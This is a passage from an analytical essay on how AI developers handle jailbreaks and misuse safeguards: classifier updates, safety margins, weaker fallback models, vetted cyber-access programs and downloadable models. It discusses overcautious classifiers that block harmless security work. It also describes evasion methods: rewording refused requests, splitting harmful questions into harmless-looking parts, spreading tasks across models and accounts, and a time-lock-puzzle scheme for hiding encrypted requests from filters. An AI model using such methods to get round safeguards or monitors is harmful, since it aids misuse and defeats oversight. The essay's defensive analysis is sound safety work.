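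With the model switched off, nobody could use the jailbreak while Anthropic worked on a fix. A developer that patches a running service leaves its users exposed until the fix ships, but they keep access to the product. Here the public could have used the technique for only three days, and legitimate users then lost the model for 19 days.

Anthropic could have searched its stored conversations for uses of the technique during those three days, since it had begun keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to investigate new jailbreaks. It doesn't mention such a search in its account of the fix.

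### Narrowing the safety margin

After the relaunch, Anthropic opened a bounty program for jailbreaks that enable hacking, but it has said little publicly about the reports submitted. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, it said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in the safeguards of Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. If "critical" is the top grade on Anthropic's scale, the statement leaves open how many high-severity jailbreaks people reported and how quickly the company fixed them.

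Anthropic had already narrowed the margin for biology in August by rewriting that classifier's constitution. It narrowed the margin for hacking with Fable 5.1, whose safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests by the company's count. Part of that reduction comes from a rule change that lets users ask the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, though not to write exploits for them. Allowing a common activity reduces false alarms even if the classifier has become no better at telling attackers from defenders.

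The September rules also permit most of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June. The researchers had to reword their request then because Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems. Source code review is now allowed, and only the exploit demonstration would clearly still be prohibited. Within about eleven weeks of the suspension, Anthropic had patched the bypass and then largely dropped the restriction it bypassed.

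Commercial pressure probably contributed. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time.

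Anthropic also measured how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 demanding computer tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two are the same model, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which its hacking safeguards intervened. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the tasks cover fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs, and that none of them involve hacking.

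The 5.1-point gap amounts to between three and four tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points if the two runs were independent. Chance alone could fairly easily produce a gap this large. Anthropic's explanation also refers to "earlier, less precise" safeguards, which suggests that the released version interferes less than the one tested.

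### What happens to blocked requests

When a classifier blocks a hacking request to Fable 5, the service tells the user and hands the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. After the July relaunch, many users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent. According to paddo, the testing company BridgeBench reran its benchmark and found that the model was unchanged but the hardest tasks were going to Opus 4.8. But the handover was absent from Okonkwo and colleagues' medical tests. In two other benchmarks, Anthropic scored Fable 5.1 zero on the tasks that its safeguards interrupted.

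The handover also creates a security problem, because the requests that look most dangerous go to a model with weaker defenses. In one prompt injection test from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, which paddo quotes, the service passed 64% of requests to a fallback model. Every successful attack came from a fallback model's answer, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

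Those numbers exaggerate the difference between the models, since the classifier had presumably sent the most obvious attacks to the fallback, and Fable 5.1 might have failed on some of them too. But Anthropic also found that the fallback models answer some requests that the newer model would have refused. Its assessment therefore rated Fable 5.1 with its safeguards as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 on its own. A stricter classifier sends more requests to the weaker fallback model, so a developer has to test the classifier and the fallback together.

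Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2, the latest version, released in November, than with Fable 5.1. Hacking blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Blocked hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8, while blocked biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5. Organizations that Anthropic has vetted can apply for Mythos 5.2 instead.

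The two 60% reductions in hacking blocks can't be combined into a total of 84%, because the September figure counts harmless requests and the November one counts all blocks. Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but the report gives no block rate for known jailbreaks to support this. False alarms also continue. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* describes an independent evaluation in which Fable 5.2 handed over a request for a plan to make an application more secure. This is a single case, but Anthropic has listed that kind of defensive work as benign since July.

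## When updating the classifier is not enough

For Fable 5, Anthropic combined an updated classifier with a wide safety margin, a weaker fallback model and separate access for vetted organizations. A better classifier prevents harm only if the harm comes after the update, can be detected in the text the classifier scores, doesn't depend on who is asking, and occurs through a service the developer controls. Otherwise, the developer needs another remedy, instead of the update or alongside it.

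### Harm done before the fix

Rapid response suits low-stakes failures, because some attacks succeed before the classifier is updated. Peng and colleagues judge the stakes by whether an attacker needs many exchanges with the jailbroken model or only a few. They warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer can cause substantial harm.

Suppose a developer blocks a jailbreak ten days after its first use. One attacker wants working attack code for a flaw in widely used software and gets it on the first day, so even an update after two days would be too late. Another attacker is trying to make something in a laboratory and has ten questions, which they ask three days apart because each depends on how the last step went. This attacker gets answers on days 0, 3, 6 and 9 and then needs a new jailbreak for the other six. If the developer had blocked the jailbreak after two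 days, this attacker would have gotten only one answer.

The delay protects people only if later questions depend on the answers to earlier ones. An attacker who can write all ten in advance can ask them on the first day and keep the answers.

Anthropic forecasts that, with its weapons classifiers, highly effective public jailbreaks will be available at most one day in every five to ten. If that holds, an attacker who needs 30 separate days of help would take at least roughly 150 to 300 days to get it. This assumes the attacker has no private jailbreak, which would remove the delay.

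Rapid response works less well for hacking than for laboratory work, because an attacker can test code immediately. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a specialized security model to find two unknown flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Together, they could let an attacker escape the sandbox that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. OpenAI reported the flaws to Google, which fixed them. Someone who had found the same flaws through a jailbreak would still have known about them after the developer blocked the jailbreak.

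The best reply, from Peng and colleagues, is that a jailbreak may give some warning, because people may use it for minor things, such as making the model swear, before anyone tries it on dangerous requests. That seems plausible for jailbreaks that circulate in public. But an attacker with a specific goal has no reason to try a private jailbreak on minor requests first. Where one answer can do serious damage, the protection has to be in place beforehand, which is the argument for a wide safety margin. Anthropic used a wide margin for biology when it launched Fable 5, blocking almost the whole subject.

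### Harm spread over many harmless requests

A harmful project can consist entirely of requests that look harmless. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) cite a threat report about people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models to write cover letters and answer interview questions. They also mention the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A classifier that blocked such requests would mostly block honest job applicants and people buying fireworks.

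To measure the problem, Brown and colleagues wrote 50 biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse and weak models usually get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. It answered 50.6% correctly when the researchers split the questions into harmless-looking parts, compared with 18.7% under the best of their ordinary jailbreaks. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the right answers were probably guesses.

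They then tested how well Llama Guard 3, an open safeguard classifier, could detect the parts, using AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama Guard scored 0.60 on the split questions and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. After retraining on a fifth of the same attacks, it scored 0.76 and 0.89. This retraining resembles a rapid-response update under ideal conditions, since the classifier learned from exactly the attacks it would face. The split questions were still much harder to detect.

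Brown and colleagues got better results by judging users instead of individual prompts. Their system kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and gave them to a language model to judge together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. Attackers could still increase false alarms by hiding their harmful requests among many harmless ones.

Histories help because weak evidence adds up. As an invented example, suppose that a certain kind of question is 1.5 times as common among an attacker's requests as among a student's. A single such question is almost no evidence. If the questions are independent, though, 20 of them multiply the odds that the account belongs to an attacker by

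1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300

But if only one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, an account with this record still has only about a 3% chance of belonging to one. That might justify having a person look at the account, but not closing it automatically.

A similar problem arises within one long conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 synthetic conversations in which a model acts as an agent, using tools such as email. In some, the user split a harmful goal into several requests, typically seven. A monitor that scored each of the agent's messages alone caught 78% of these conversations, and one that also considered the earlier messages caught 94%.

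Both figures are for a monitor allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. That is far too many for automatic blocking, and would be a heavy load even for human reviewers on a large service. Most of the models tested as monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

The monitors' timing was also poor. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm. The better monitors managed this in only a third to a half of the conversations, mostly because they flagged too early, often at preparatory steps. An early flag stops the attack, but many harmless projects begin with the same steps. None of the main results involve attackers who tried to evade the monitors.

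Monitoring accounts doesn't help much when an attacker uses several models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed that an attacker can give the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a well-guarded model and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker, unguarded one. The developer of the well-guarded model might then find nothing harmful in its records. An attacker can also spread requests over several accounts with one developer. Checking customers' identities makes this harder, and Anthropic and OpenAI now do so for users who want fewer restrictions on hacking requests.

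### Requests that depend on who asks

A security tester and a criminal can send a model exactly the same request to break into a company's network. More training examples can't help a classifier separate them, because the only difference is that the tester has permission. The developer can block both requests, allow both, or find out who is asking.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers security professionals its most capable models with fewer blocks, at three levels of access called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Applicants describe their organization and security work, and declare that they meet certain security requirements. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. Individuals can get only Defense access, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized access.

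Anthropic may turn down an organization whose main business isn't defensive security or whose identity it can't confirm. It also considers whether a government could force the organization to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Approved companies may use the models on their own code and systems. They need separate approval to do security work for clients, because Anthropic has vetted the company but not its clients.

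Anthropic continues its checks after approving participants. It normally requires them to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access. The exception is organizations it has already exempted from data retention on its Fable or Mythos models, for which it has to rely much more on the initial vetting.

To guard against stolen accounts, Anthropic requires Defense users to switch to phishing-resistant login methods and stop using API keys by December 15, 2026. Until then, their keys expire after seven days.

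OpenAI started a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI may limit access to the more permissive models where it can't see how customers use them, for example when it keeps no data or when customers connect through another company's platform. The program now operates as Daybreak, which has two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as finding flaws, reviewing code and analyzing malware, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for security work.

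Individuals have to show a government ID to get trusted cyber access from OpenAI, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since September 1, 2026, they also need a hardware-backed passkey, and those without one go back to standard access. For organizations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a check of the business, followed by an internal review of whether it is eligible and suitable. OpenAI also weighs the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. OpenAI's rules limit requests to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test.

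According to OpenAI's own figures, which Free Press Journal reports, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol model completed 1.5% of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting around a login. The share was 2% with Daybreak Blue access and 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available through Daybreak Red. Blue users therefore get hardly more help than the public with the most dangerous hacking requests. The difference may be larger for the defensive work that Blue is meant for, which the test doesn't measure.

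The main weakness of vetted access is that it checks the person and not the task, so a genuine security tester could still use the model on a system without permission. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers in November 2026 and added checks on whether the model's behavior matches what the user is authorized to do. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* also lists monitoring of hacking tasks, limits on requests that could severely harm essential services, and a default rule that software can connect only from approved networks. The article gives no figures on how often these checks catch misuse.

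Even imperfect vetting reduces the number of people a developer has to watch, from all users to several thousand with known identities. It also makes a strict public classifier easier to justify, because professionals who pass the vetting can use a less restricted model, though this doesn't help those who are not admitted. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers feel the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models without safeguards.

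### Models that people can download

A software patch protects only the computers that have it, so organizations have to find every affected computer, test the patch and schedule the change. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls or supplies, so once the developer replaces the classifier there, all new requests go through the new version.

This is a real advantage over most software, but an update may not cover every user. Customers can reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as through Anthropic, and the safeguards aren't identical everywhere. For example, Anthropic says that Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. A developer has to confirm that an update works on each platform, and the update can't protect against misuse by customers the developer has exempted from the classifiers.

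With a downloadable model, the developer loses this control. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without a classifier and train away its tendency to refuse. The developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, and if it publishes a better classifier, only people who want the protection will install it.

Brown and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, both of which people can download, as examples of strong models willing to answer harmful questions. They kept only the 4,042 questions on which these two models and GPT-4.1 gave the same answer. Claude's safeguards stopped it from answering 1,227 of these, all of which the two downloadable models had answered, although agreement between models doesn't prove that an answer is right.

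The same data weaken the finding about split requests. An attacker with the hardware to run DeepSeek-V3 would not have needed to trick GPT-5 into helping with those 50 questions. The technique matters when the guarded model can do something that no downloadable model can, and questions chosen this way can't test that case.

Classifiers can be defended in a similar way. They help prevent misuse of any capabilities that the best hosted models have and downloadable models lack, but only until a downloadable model catches up. Running the largest downloadable models also takes expensive hardware, so many people probably use them through a hosting company, which can add a classifier. For people who run the models themselves, the developer has to make its decisions before release. It can test the model without safeguards and keep the weights private if the model is too dangerous.

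### A theoretical limit on filters

A classifier that uses much less computation than the model it guards may miss things that the model can work out. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model and lacks full access to its internals. The filter must also let ordinary prompts through, since otherwise it could block everything.

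The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of time to solve even for someone with many computers. To make one, a person multiplies two secret prime numbers p and q to get n, picks a number r, and asks for the remainder when n divides

r^(2^t)

Without knowing p and q, the only known way to find the answer is to square r, keep the remainder, square that, and so on, t times in a row. The person who made the puzzle can take a shortcut by dividing the exponent 2^t by (p − 1)(q − 1) and using only the remainder as the exponent.

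For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 77. The exponent is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6 × 10 = 60. The answer is therefore 2⁴ = 16. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 also gives 16. With enormous primes and a t in the billions, the shortcut is still quick for anyone who knows p and q, while everyone else has to do billions of squarings.

In Ball and colleagues' proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request so that reading it requires solving the puzzle. A language model chooses its words partly with random numbers, so the attacker hides the encrypted request in ordinary-looking text by using it in place of those numbers. The resulting prompt looks like any other because the encrypted request looks random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle. The guarded model recovers the encrypted request, solves the puzzle and follows the request, but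 the filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

The result depends on time-lock puzzles existing, which cryptographers assume but haven't proved. It also requires a model that recovers hidden numbers from its prompts and uses them to solve puzzles. Ball and colleagues built such a model for the proof and acknowledge that its behavior may be contrived. They reply that theoretical weaknesses have become real ones before, such as the one attackers used in 2016 to steal over $60 million through contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. That precedent is a reason to take the result seriously, but it isn't evidence that Claude or ChatGPT has a similar weakness.

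The theorem on prompts also doesn't cover a classifier that scores the model's answer. Ball and colleagues have a separate result for answers, which holds even for filters that use more computation than the model. It applies when judging harm is extremely hard, and they say filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognize. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs an answer a person can follow, so a classifier that receives both the prompt and the answer has a good chance of recognizing it. If the answer is encoded, the classifier has to be able to decode it.

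Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe without access to its internals. Anthropic's 2026 probe has some of that access because it scores the model's activations. The proof therefore doesn't rule out such a probe, though it doesn't show that one works either. For developers who use separate classifiers, the proof is another reason to upgrade them along with the main model.

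### Choosing a remedy

A developer can combine several remedies, though the quickest is rarely a good permanent fix. Lowering the classifier's threshold widens the safety margin and can provide protection during the days it takes to prepare an update. A fallback model makes the wider margin easier for users to accept, but it doesn't stop attacks that the classifier misses. If attacks of the same kind keep getting through, another update is unlikely to solve the problem, and the developer may need to redesign the classifier, as Anthropic did when it restructured its weapons classifiers.

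Vetted access takes too long to set up after a jailbreak, so a developer needs it in place before a dispute over dual-use requests begins. Retraining the main model is also slow, but it is the only one of these remedies that can make the model itself refuse when a classifier fails. Withdrawing the model makes sense if a jailbreak gives attackers serious help they can't get elsewhere and nothing quicker will stop it. By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 jailbreak didn't meet that test.

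| Remedy | Speed | Coverage | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the classifier | Often 1 to 10 days at Anthropic | The reported jailbreak and similar ones, for everyone on the hosted service | Some new refusals, often in the field the jailbreak imitated |
| Widen the safety margin | Probably hours if only the threshold changes | Attacks that score just below the old threshold, but not well-disguised ones | More refusals of harmless requests, concentrated in sensitive fields |
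| Hand flagged requests to a weaker model | Immediate once the handover exists | Limits the help available on flagged requests, though the weaker model may be easier to attack | Weaker answers instead of refusals |
| Vetted access | About a week per application at Anthropic, and much longer to set up | Requests whose legitimacy depends on the user, but not misuse by approved users | Identity checks, usually data retention, and exclusion for those who don't qualify |
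| Retrain the main model | Weeks to months | Can work where classifiers fail, but may not carry over to new wordings | Unexpected changes in the model's other behavior |
| Withdraw the model | Within a day for a hosted model | All use of the hosted model, but no downloaded copies | Everyone loses the model, for 19 days in the case of Fable 5 |
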